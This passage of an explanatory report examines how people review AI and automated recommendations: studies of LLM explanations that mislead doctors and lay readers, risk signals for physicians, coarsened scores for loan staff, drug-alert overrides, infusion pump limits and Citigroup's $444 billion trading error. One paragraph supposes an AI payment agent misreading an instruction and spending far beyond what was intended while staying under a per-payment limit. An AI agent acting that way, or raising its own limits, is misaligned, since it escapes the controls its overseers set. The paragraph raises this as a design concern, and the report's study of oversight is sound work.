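| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With an LLM's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's explanations produced the highest average accuracy, but they also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held at other error rates, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). The results of Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students implied a similar threshold of 52%.

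The explanations were persuasive whether the prediction was right or wrong, because a separate model made the prediction and the LLM then wrote a justification for it. In one case the model mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and the LLM described the mole's shape, colour and border in terms that fitted melanoma. The description drew on ambiguous features that were partly present, so a lay reader had little chance of noticing the error. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

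*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the published figures for the public are the same as those above.

### Were the physicians resistant?

Physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians from wrong advice. They found that 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

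Accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to wrong AI advice here. Physicians got only 11.5% of diagnoses right before seeing the AI's answer, and perhaps fewer on the images that the AI also got wrong, so their accuracy could barely fall. If a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, accuracy would not change even though the physician had followed bad advice. To measure resistance, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer, regardless of their initial diagnosis.

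The physicians seem to have relied too little on the AI when it was right. It was right on roughly four-fifths of the images, but physicians using it put the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time and included it among their top three about 60% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 points with an LLM's explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the explanations helped physicians judge how sure to be. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with them and 0.08 without AI. A hospital could use this, for example by sending a specialist the cases a physician is unsure about.

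### A field experiment with reasons for rejection

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations of AI recommendations in real screening work outside medicine and finance. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 less specialised screeners assessed 48 entries to a 2024 competition for ideas on health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

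*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that AI recommendations given without reasons improved evaluators' decisions. Adding reasons made the evaluators follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and so turned down more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking the entry themselves.

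The finding matters for banks and insurers because they also reject applications and rarely learn which rejections were mistakes. But it is still tentative. An earlier version of the paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), instead emphasised that people who engaged more deeply with the AI's subjective reasons for failing an entry agreed with it more, particularly when they saw the bare recommendation. The study also measured correctness against the panel's opinion, because nobody knew which ideas would succeed.

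### Counter-evidence from radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about having the AI explain its advice. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short clinical description. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

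Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a brief answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. The following table, which shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's first choice, doesn't support this.

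| Form of advice | AI diagnosis and reasons both right | AI diagnosis right, reasons wrong | AI diagnosis and reasons both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong AI diagnoses equally often whether the AI gave step-by-step reasoning or a brief answer. The biggest difference was that radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning more often accepted a correct diagnosis supported by wrong reasons. This improved their accuracy, but a radiologist who was using the reasons to check the diagnosis would have become more suspicious.

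Radiologists in the step-by-step group also had better advice to follow, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and reasons were correct. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. Each figure for wrong advice is also based on only a handful of cases, because the AI made few errors in a set of 20.

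The 80% for the list of diagnoses is the most worrying number in the table. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth, even though physicians use such lists to keep an open mind.

### When reasons help

An AI's stated reason helps a reviewer detect errors only if it would look different when the recommendation was wrong. Suppose an LLM's recommendations are right 80% of the time, and it writes a convincing reason for 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. A convincing reason should then raise a reviewer's confidence in a recommendation only from 80% to about 82% (the odds go from 4 to 1 to 4 × 90 / 80, or 4.5 to 1). Most of the confidence people gain from reading the reason is unjustified.

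Now suppose the reviewer can see and check the facts the recommendation depends on, and that these facts look convincing for 90% of right recommendations but only 30% of wrong ones. If the facts look convincing, the chance that the recommendation is right rises to 92% (odds of 12 to 1). If they don't, it falls to 36%, which is a good reason to override the recommendation.

The microlending experiment probably resembled the second situation, because evaluators could see when the factors behind a refusal contradicted it. Xu's lay participants were in the first situation, because the LLM wrote its text to fit the prediction and they lacked the knowledge to test it. Jabbour's clinicians had the relevant knowledge, but the explanations still did not significantly protect them from a biased model. Reasons seem most likely to help when they point to something specific in the file that the reviewer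 can verify faster than redoing the whole task.

### A traffic light for physicians

Another approach is to warn reviewers how far to trust each recommendation. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to their trial of errors planted in a chatbot's advice. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted.

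Half the physicians also received two signals. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations. The other was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of judgements by three LLMs from different families. Physicians who received these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

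In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the signals may have reversed about half of that loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases rose by an average of about 15 points. But the main result combines all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the signals also made physicians reject some good advice or take longer.

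It also doesn't show whether the physicians checked more carefully. The light could identify the three bad recommendations, whereas the benchmark figure was the same for every case and could only change a physician's general level of trust. A red light in effect gave the physician the output of three more machines, so the physician could do better by following it without thinking any harder.

Because the trial had only two groups, we can't tell how much of the 7.6-point gain came from machine checking and how much from better human judgement. A third group could have received only the benchmark figure. A fourth could have worked without lights while software withheld every recommendation that the three LLMs rated poorly. If this fourth group had done as well as the group with lights, the lights would have added nothing beyond the machine check. Knowing how the three LLMs would have scored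 alone would also help. The lights were the only part of the remedy that could distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, so the machine check probably accounts for much of the gain.

The check may work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes itself. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors they tested, so the other LLMs had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a misleading case causes ChatGPT to err, the other three LLMs may err too and give the wrong recommendation a green light, which would look to the physician like an endorsement.

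A red light is also less likely to be correct when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights would be correct. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, only about 30% of red lights would be. Physicians who see seven false alarms in every ten red lights may start to ignore the lights, as operators ignored the alarms Parasuraman and Riley described. One in five wrong recommendations would still appear without a red light, and physicians might check those less than they would have without any signal.

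### Withholding advice that might mislead

Software could withhold doubtful advice instead of marking it. The evidence for this comes from an older laboratory experiment in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without.

The AI was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 assessments. Clinicians working with it gave the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of those, and changed fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Review cut the error rate from about 9% to 3.6%, a much better result than in most of the experiments described so far. The AI reduced the average reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds.

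Automation bias still caused 45.5% of all errors made with AI. In these 132 assessments, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing its wrong advice. The clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes, had been told not to rely on it completely, and could see its confidence level for each diagnosis. All 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

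The researchers then calculated, for each level of the AI's output, whether its advice was more likely to correct or mislead a clinician. They proposed hiding the advice at levels where it was more likely to mislead, and estimated that this would reduce misled diagnoses by 41.7%, from 132 to about 77.

No clinician used this system. The researchers simulated it by using each clinician's diagnosis from the round without AI wherever the system would have hidden the advice. They used the same assessments to choose the range to hide and to estimate the benefit, which tends to make an estimate too optimistic. Real clinicians might also react to the missing advice. Some would guess that the scan was difficult and look longer, while others might assume that the AI had found nothing, which would be an omission error. Hiding advice would probably also use up some of the time the AI had saved.

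### Less detail for loan specialists

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) found that loan specialists made better decisions when they were given less information, whereas the traffic light gave physicians more. The 150 participants worked as loan officers, underwriters and processors. They reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned $0.10 each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid or refused one that the borrower had not repaid.

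Some participants had no AI, and some saw its score for each applicant. The other three groups saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Dreyfuss and Hoong had worked out in advance that the 50% threshold should be close to the best, because someone relying on the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving at that score.

Less information can help. Suppose a specialist distrusts the AI and approves a loan only if the AI's score is above 60%. When she sees a score of 55%, she refuses an applicant who will probably repay. If she learns only that the score is above 50%, she approves, because it could be anything up to 100%. The simpler message groups borderline cases she would have got wrong with clearer ones she would have got right.

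Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the score. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered participants a choice, more than half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the full score. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal were willing to give up over a third of their bonus per case to get it.

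The simpler signal is a remedy for algorithm aversion. In the experiment, the specialists' own reading of the application did not help predict repayment once the AI's score was known, so the best policy was to follow the AI every time. The 4-point gain closed only 40% of the gap between the specialists who saw the full score and this ideal. Specialists with the simpler signal still fell about 6 points short, largely because they disagreed with the AI too often or on the wrong cases. A signal that makes people follow the AI more will probably also make them follow its errors more.

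The result may reverse for reviewers who know something useful that the AI doesn't. The Chinese loan officers who interviewed applicants for half an hour would have good reason to trust their own impression over a score of 51%, but much less over a score of 99%. A yes-or-no signal hides this difference, though the German traffic-light systems at least have a separate colour for unclear cases.

The right threshold also depends on costs. Participants earned the same amount for either kind of correct decision, so 50% was the right threshold for them. A lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should approve only when the chance of repayment exceeds 83% (5/6).

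The AI improved men's accuracy nearly four times as much as women's, although the two groups did about equally well without it. Specialists with less experience also gained more. Using a statistical model, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a threshold for each person based on their past decisions would add another 2.5 points. A bank that did this would need to record enough decisions by each specialist to make the prediction reliable.

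### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

None of these remedies deals directly with the problem that reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare. Airport security addresses this with threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and right after responding, the screener learns that it was a test. This makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback and lets managers measure how many threats screeners catch.

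A hospital or bank could similarly insert known wrong recommendations into a reviewer's ordinary work. There is no evidence from medicine or finance that this improves checking. Evans and colleagues planted mammograms, which shows that the method is practical, but they did so to measure misses, not to improve attention. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, improved the detection of rare targets but also caused more false alarms.

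Measuring a catch rate takes far fewer planted errors than changing reviewers' behaviour. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 recommendations a week and 10 of them are wrong. Planting 10 more errors a week would raise the share that is wrong from 1% to only about 2%. Raising it to 10% would take 100 planted errors a week and add a tenth to the workload. But 100 planted errors over a whole year would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 40% to within about 10 percentage points.

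Planted cases might mainly make reviewers more willing to override the system, so more alert reviewers may not make fewer errors overall. The planted errors would also have to resemble the system's real ones. Someone also has to stop each test case before it takes effect, so that a planted overdose approved by a nurse never reaches the patient and a planted refusal confirmed by a loan officer never reaches the customer.

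### Giving people only the uncertain cases

Sending reviewers fewer cases is another way to make errors less rare among the cases they see. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that estimated each application's chance of passing its first screening and sorted applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Staff could then concentrate on the "To Review" group.

Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 200 cases as uncertain, including 35 of the 50 errors. As in the earlier examples, the reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct recommendations.

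| | Review all 1,000 cases | Review the 200 uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 20 | 14 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 19 | 3.3 |
| Wrong final decisions | 49 | 39.3 |

The reviewer does a fifth of the work and leaves fewer wrong decisions uncorrected. The advantage might be larger still, because 17.5% of the referred cases contain an error, compared with 5% of all cases, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

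The 15 errors among the confident cases would go through unreviewed. Reviewing those 800 cases would correct six errors but wrongly override about 16 correct recommendations, so it would be worthwhile only if an AI error did at least 2.6 times as much harm as a needless override. In cancer screening, it easily could. Referral also depends on the AI's uncertainty being related to its errors. If the two were unrelated, the 200 referred cases would contain only about ten errors, and the reviewer would reduce the total from 50 to 49.8. Referral would not have helped the couple living on a severance payment, because the German lender's rules would have produced a confident refusal.

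Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that dividing cases between people and AI is impossible where a person must make every final decision, and that such a division can waste information when the two would do better together. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations support dividing cases for chest X-rays, and the German screening study suggests that skipping the least suspicious mammograms would miss few cancers. Both results are projections from data in which radiologists read the images. A trial would have to send some cases through without human review, follow those patients or borrowers long enough to find the missed errors, and compare the harm with that in a group whose cases were all reviewed by people. In a lending trial, the lender would also have to approve a random sample of applicants whom the AI confidently refused, and see how many repaid.

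## Warnings that can be overridden and limits that cannot

Software can also check a decision after a person has made it, then either warn the person or refuse to carry it out. Hospitals and trading firms have long used both kinds of control, mostly with simple rules instead of AI. The same rules can check an AI's recommendation as easily as a person's order.

### From a passive warning to a hard limit

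The controls differ in what the user has to do to go ahead.

| Control | What the user must do to proceed |
|---|---|
| Passive warning | Nothing |
| Confirmation box | Click to dismiss it |
| Required reason | Choose or type a reason |
| Second approver | Get another person to agree |
| Hard limit | Change the order |

The first three are soft limits, because the user can override them without anyone else's approval. Requiring a second approver is a hard limit for the user but not for the institution, which can still let the order through.

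Hospitals usually call a hard limit a "hard stop", but the term has more than one meaning. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses it for an alert that blocks an action altogether or requires a third party to override it. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that the prescriber has to answer before continuing, even if a click is enough. A hospital that reports good results from "hard stops" may therefore have tested alerts that prescribers could override themselves.

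### How often prescribers override drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's other drugs and known allergies, and shows an alert when it finds a conflict. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not yet passed peer review, pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found that prescribers overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). An older, peer-reviewed paper, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), reviewed several types of alert and found override rates from 46% to 96%.

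Overriding an alert is right when the alert is a false alarm. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically appropriate. Staff there overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and were right in most cases.

We can therefore learn little from the override rate unless we know what share of the overrides were appropriate. Suppose prescribers override 80 of 100 alerts and the 20 they accept are all correct. If 90% of the overrides are appropriate, prescribers have overridden eight of 28 correct alerts, or 29%. If only 30% are appropriate, they have overridden 56 of 76, or 74%.

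Both figures are realistic, because studies disagree widely about how many overrides are appropriate. The 2020 review gives these ranges:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

In two of the studies, both done in intensive care units at around the same time, prescribers overrode about 87% and 92% of interaction alerts. The researchers judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% appropriate in the second. Assessors within each study usually agreed with each other, so the difference may be because the studies covered different interactions or used different standards. O'Sullivan and colleagues found an equally wide range, with inappropriate overrides making up from 3.2% to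 over 90% of the total.

Some inappropriate overrides hurt patients. Five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked at harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

Requiring a reason does not seem to make prescribers much more selective. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended", at 33%. That is a good reason if someone then monitors the patient, but the recorded reason doesn't show whether anyone did.

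Prescribers accept some alerts much more often than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break these drugs down. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a drug, but only 40% when there was such a record. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again, which is also among the most common reasons for overriding other alerts.

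If software showed fewer false alarms, prescribers might take the remaining alerts more seriously. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss important ones. A review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, found that alerts were more often relevant when they drew on the patient's own data. It also found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with alerts reduces medication errors, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm to patients.

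### A trial of a nearly hard stop

Since prescribers override so many alerts, a hospital might want to make overriding harder. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2010, with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Strom called the combination "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine.

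Half the clinicians got a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless they used a deliberately inconvenient method to certify that the patient needed both drugs. The others worked under the hospitals' usual system, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57.2% of alerts with the nearly hard stop and 13.5% with the usual system.

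The difference is large, but the 10-minute cut-off may exaggerate it. If a pharmacist in the control group called after half an hour and persuaded the clinician to cancel the order, the cancellation would not have counted. A clinician who met the nearly hard stop but reordered the drug an hour later would still have counted as a success.

The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had received one of the drugs late. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the nearly hard stop was so obviously effective that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

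The nearly hard stop appeared 194 times, and clinicians abandoned 111 of those orders. At the control group's rate, they would have abandoned about 26. The stop therefore prevented about 85 additional orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or roughly one delay for every 21 orders prevented. The benefit outweighs the harm if a delay does less than 21 times as much harm as the average prevented order would have done. We can't determine this from the trial, because it did not measure how many bleeds the stop prevented. Some of the 85 orders may also have been appropriate.

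A true hard stop would also have blocked the other 83 orders, including those for patients who needed both drugs. After the trial, about 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals still received the two drugs together. Strom says this is sometimes justified, as for patients with HIV. Legitimate exceptions were therefore fairly common even for an interaction that experts agreed was dangerous.

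Other hospitals have had better experiences with hard stops. TechTarget quotes the review by Powers and colleagues, in which two studies reported that clinicians accepted hard stops well. One of them suggested that this was because the stops were rare. Powers and colleagues recommend assessing possible harms carefully and involving users throughout the design.

### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

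Many infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, have soft and hard dose limits for the same drug. The hospital loads the list of drugs and their limits onto the pump. When a nurse enters a dose above the soft limit, the pump displays a warning, which the nurse can override. If the dose is above the hard limit, the nurse has to enter a lower dose.

Suppose a drug has a soft limit of 10 units an hour and a hard limit of 20, and a nurse means to enter 2.5. If she leaves out the decimal point and enters 25, the hard limit stops her. If she enters 12.5, she sees a warning and can override it. If she enters 5.2, the pump starts without a warning, although the dose is about twice what the doctor ordered.

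The hospital can't remove this gap by lowering the limits, because some patients need 12 units and others need 5. The pump could detect the smaller error only by comparing the nurse's entry with the doctor's order for that patient. This check would not help if the order were wrong, as it was at UCSF.

The limits also apply only if the nurse selects the right drug. Many pumps have a basic mode that delivers fluid at a chosen rate without drug-specific limits. A nurse who uses this mode for a dangerous drug bypasses the hard limit without overriding anything.

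### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

An order at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 triggered both soft and hard limits. A trader on a London desk meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. No AI recommended the trade, though an algorithm executed part of it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the events almost minute by minute.

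The trader was creating a basket, a group of shares to be traded together, to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order system had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket contained about $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader checked the value before continuing, but looked at a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

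At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 concerned hard limits and the rest concerned soft limits. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down.

The most useful warning would have been the one about the basket's total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list, about 40 screens down. Because of the missing price data, it showed no total and read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

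A second pop-up then showed the total value of the orders that remained after the hard limits, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

Displaying the total seemed a promising remedy in the Revlon case, but Citigroup's trader was shown a total almost 3,400 times the intended sale and still confirmed it with this second click. A clear number helps a reviewer notice an error only if the reviewer reads it. The trader had just checked the value and dismissed 646 soft warnings, and may have seen the last box as one more obstacle.

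### Which controls worked

The next table follows the basket from the order system to the market.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
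| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The regulators report different totals only because they count at different points. The PRA's summary highlights the $196 billion that left the order system, while an FCA announcement highlights the $189 billion that reached the algorithm. The $7 billion difference is the value of the seven rejected orders. Adding it to the $248 billion that the hard limits blocked gives the $255 billion that the FCA describes as blocked. The PRA also counts 65 hard-limit warnings where the FCA counts 58 blocked orders, probably because seven orders broke both hard limits.

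Those two limits, $2 billion and 200 million shares, applied to each company's shares separately. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders fell below the $2 billion limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and in May 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The mistaken basket was 111 times as large. The FCA concludes that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order.

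The algorithm was supposed to spread its sales over the day, which gave people time to intervene. The trader cancelled the remaining sales at 09:10, after $1.4 billion had gone through on exchanges in 13 countries. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% from the previous day's close, and the error cost Citigroup $48 million.

Staff who monitored trading did not stop the order. The team responsible was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate any of 284 alerts about very large orders. While the market fell, the covering team phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the error after noticing an unexpected position on a separate risk screen.

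Automatic controls reduced the damage, but Citigroup had weakened one of them. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, it raised the price movement that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%. It did not review the change until after the error. Within two weeks of the error, it restored the 5% setting, lowered the hard limit for a single order to $250 million and introduced the $4 billion limit on baskets in London. The two fines totalled about £62 million.

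A firm also has to control who can change a limit, because a limit that a trader can raise before placing an order is in effect a soft limit. The PRA found that traders in another part of the business had changed a maximum-value setting 985 times in little more than a year without the approval the firm's policy required.

An earlier error at the same firm shows how a hard limit can cause harm. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. An exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two but sent only the first part before trading closed, and did not notice the rejected sale until afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when it fell back the next morning. Like the treatment delays in Strom's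 trial, this loss came from blocking a legitimate order without an easy way to complete it.

### Limits that market rules require

The law requires many financial firms to have such controls. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake.

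In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders, and the number of messages they send to an exchange. A firm can still submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

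These rules let firms decide how large the limits should be. The PRA's rule likewise requires "appropriate trading thresholds and limits". Citigroup had several limits in place when it created the $444 billion basket, so a regulator that checks only whether limits exist could miss ones that are set too high.

An institution that lets an AI agent trade or make payments faces the same choice between limiting each transaction and limiting the total. An agent with a limit of $100 per payment could misinterpret an instruction and make 1,000 payments of $90, spending $90,000 without breaking the limit. Most of Citigroup's orders similarly stayed below $2 billion each. A daily limit of $500 would stop the agent after five payments. The agent also must not be able to raise its own limit.

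### When a hard limit is justified

A hard limit stops every order that breaks it, including the legitimate ones. A soft limit lets users decide, so its value depends on how well they distinguish mistakes from exceptions. Suppose a share q of the orders above a limit are legitimate. When users see a soft warning, they abandon a share c of the mistaken orders and a share w of the legitimate ones. Let H be the harm from a mistaken order that goes through and D the harm from blocking a legitimate one. Changing the soft limit to a hard one does more good than harm if

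(1 − q) × (1 − c) × H > q × (1 − w) × D

The left side is the harm from mistakes that users would have let through, and the right side is the harm from blocking legitimate orders that they would have completed.

If users override 80% of warnings whether or not the order is a mistake, c and w are both 20% and cancel out. A hard limit is then justified if H is more than q / (1 − q) times D. If 1% of the orders above the limit are legitimate, the limit is justified if a mistake does more than about a hundredth as much harm as a needless block. In an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts were appropriate, a mistake would have to do almost 13 times as much harm as a needless block to justify turning all the alerts into hard limits.

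The case for a hard limit is weaker when users are better at telling mistaken orders from legitimate ones. If a warning leads them to abandon 90% of mistaken orders and only 10% of legitimate ones, H has to be nine times as high as before to justify a hard limit. A hospital should therefore find out how well its staff respond to a soft warning before replacing it with a hard limit.

The formula works only if software can identify which orders break the limit. This is easy for "more than $4 billion" or "more than 20 units an hour", but not for "an unwise loan". The software also needs the necessary data. Citigroup's soft limit on total value could not display the total because a price was missing, and a hard limit that depended on the same price would have needed a rule for missing prices. Blocking every order until the price was available would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but also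 any legitimate orders placed in the meantime.

A higher limit usually blocks fewer legitimate orders but lets more mistakes through. New York's $4 billion limit was 69 times the London trader's intended sale, so it would have blocked few ordinary trades but allowed a mistaken sale of $3 billion. An institution can use a high hard limit for extreme errors and a lower soft limit for smaller ones, as many infusion pumps do.

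An exception route lowers D because a legitimate order is delayed instead of lost. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that let a clinician continue after consulting a pharmacist or specialist. The route also has to work quickly. Strom's nearly hard stop had an exception route that let clinicians certify that a patient needed both drugs, but some patients still waited for days.

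The person who grants exceptions may also be better able to catch errors than someone who confirms every order. If 1% of the orders above a limit are legitimate and users notice none of the mistakes first, 99% of the requests that reach this person are mistakes, and errors this common are harder to miss. But the approver still needs separate information, which the extra approvers of the Revlon payment lacked.

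### Errors that no limit can catch

A limit can't catch a mistake that looks like an ordinary order. If Citigroup's trader had entered $58 million correctly but chosen the wrong index, or bought the shares instead of selling them, the order would have passed every limit on size. A dose limit would also miss a normal dose given to the wrong patient, unless the software also checks who the patient is.

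Many wrong AI recommendations are outputs the system is permitted to give. When software marks a mammogram with a visible tumour as "no suspicious finding", that output is valid and is correct for most women. A credit model that refuses a good applicant has also returned one of its two permitted answers. A rule could force a second reading or block the refusal only if it could distinguish these errors from correct outputs, and software that could do that reliably would in effect be a better model.

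Limits on orders are also poorly suited to omission errors. A maximum dose prevents a nurse from giving too much of a drug, but does nothing if nobody orders a drug the patient needs. Software can require a clinician to record a test result before discharging a patient, but the hospital has to know in advance which step people might leave out.

A hard limit on the number of tablets has one advantage over human reviewers, because it blocks an AI's recommendation of 39 tablets however persuasive the AI's explanation is. But if the AI recommends two tablets for a patient who should have none, the limit allows the order, and stopping it depends on someone who knows the patient.

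## What the law asks of the human reviewer

A legal rule on human review might require only that a person sign each decision. It might also require that this person have the skill, information and authority to disagree. A stricter rule would require evidence that reviewers catch errors, which an institution can get only by finding out which recommendations were wrong. None of the main rules in the European Union, Britain and the United States clearly requires this evidence, though some come closer than others.

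### A law that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act heavily regulates. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, addresses the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when people use the system's recommendations to make decisions.

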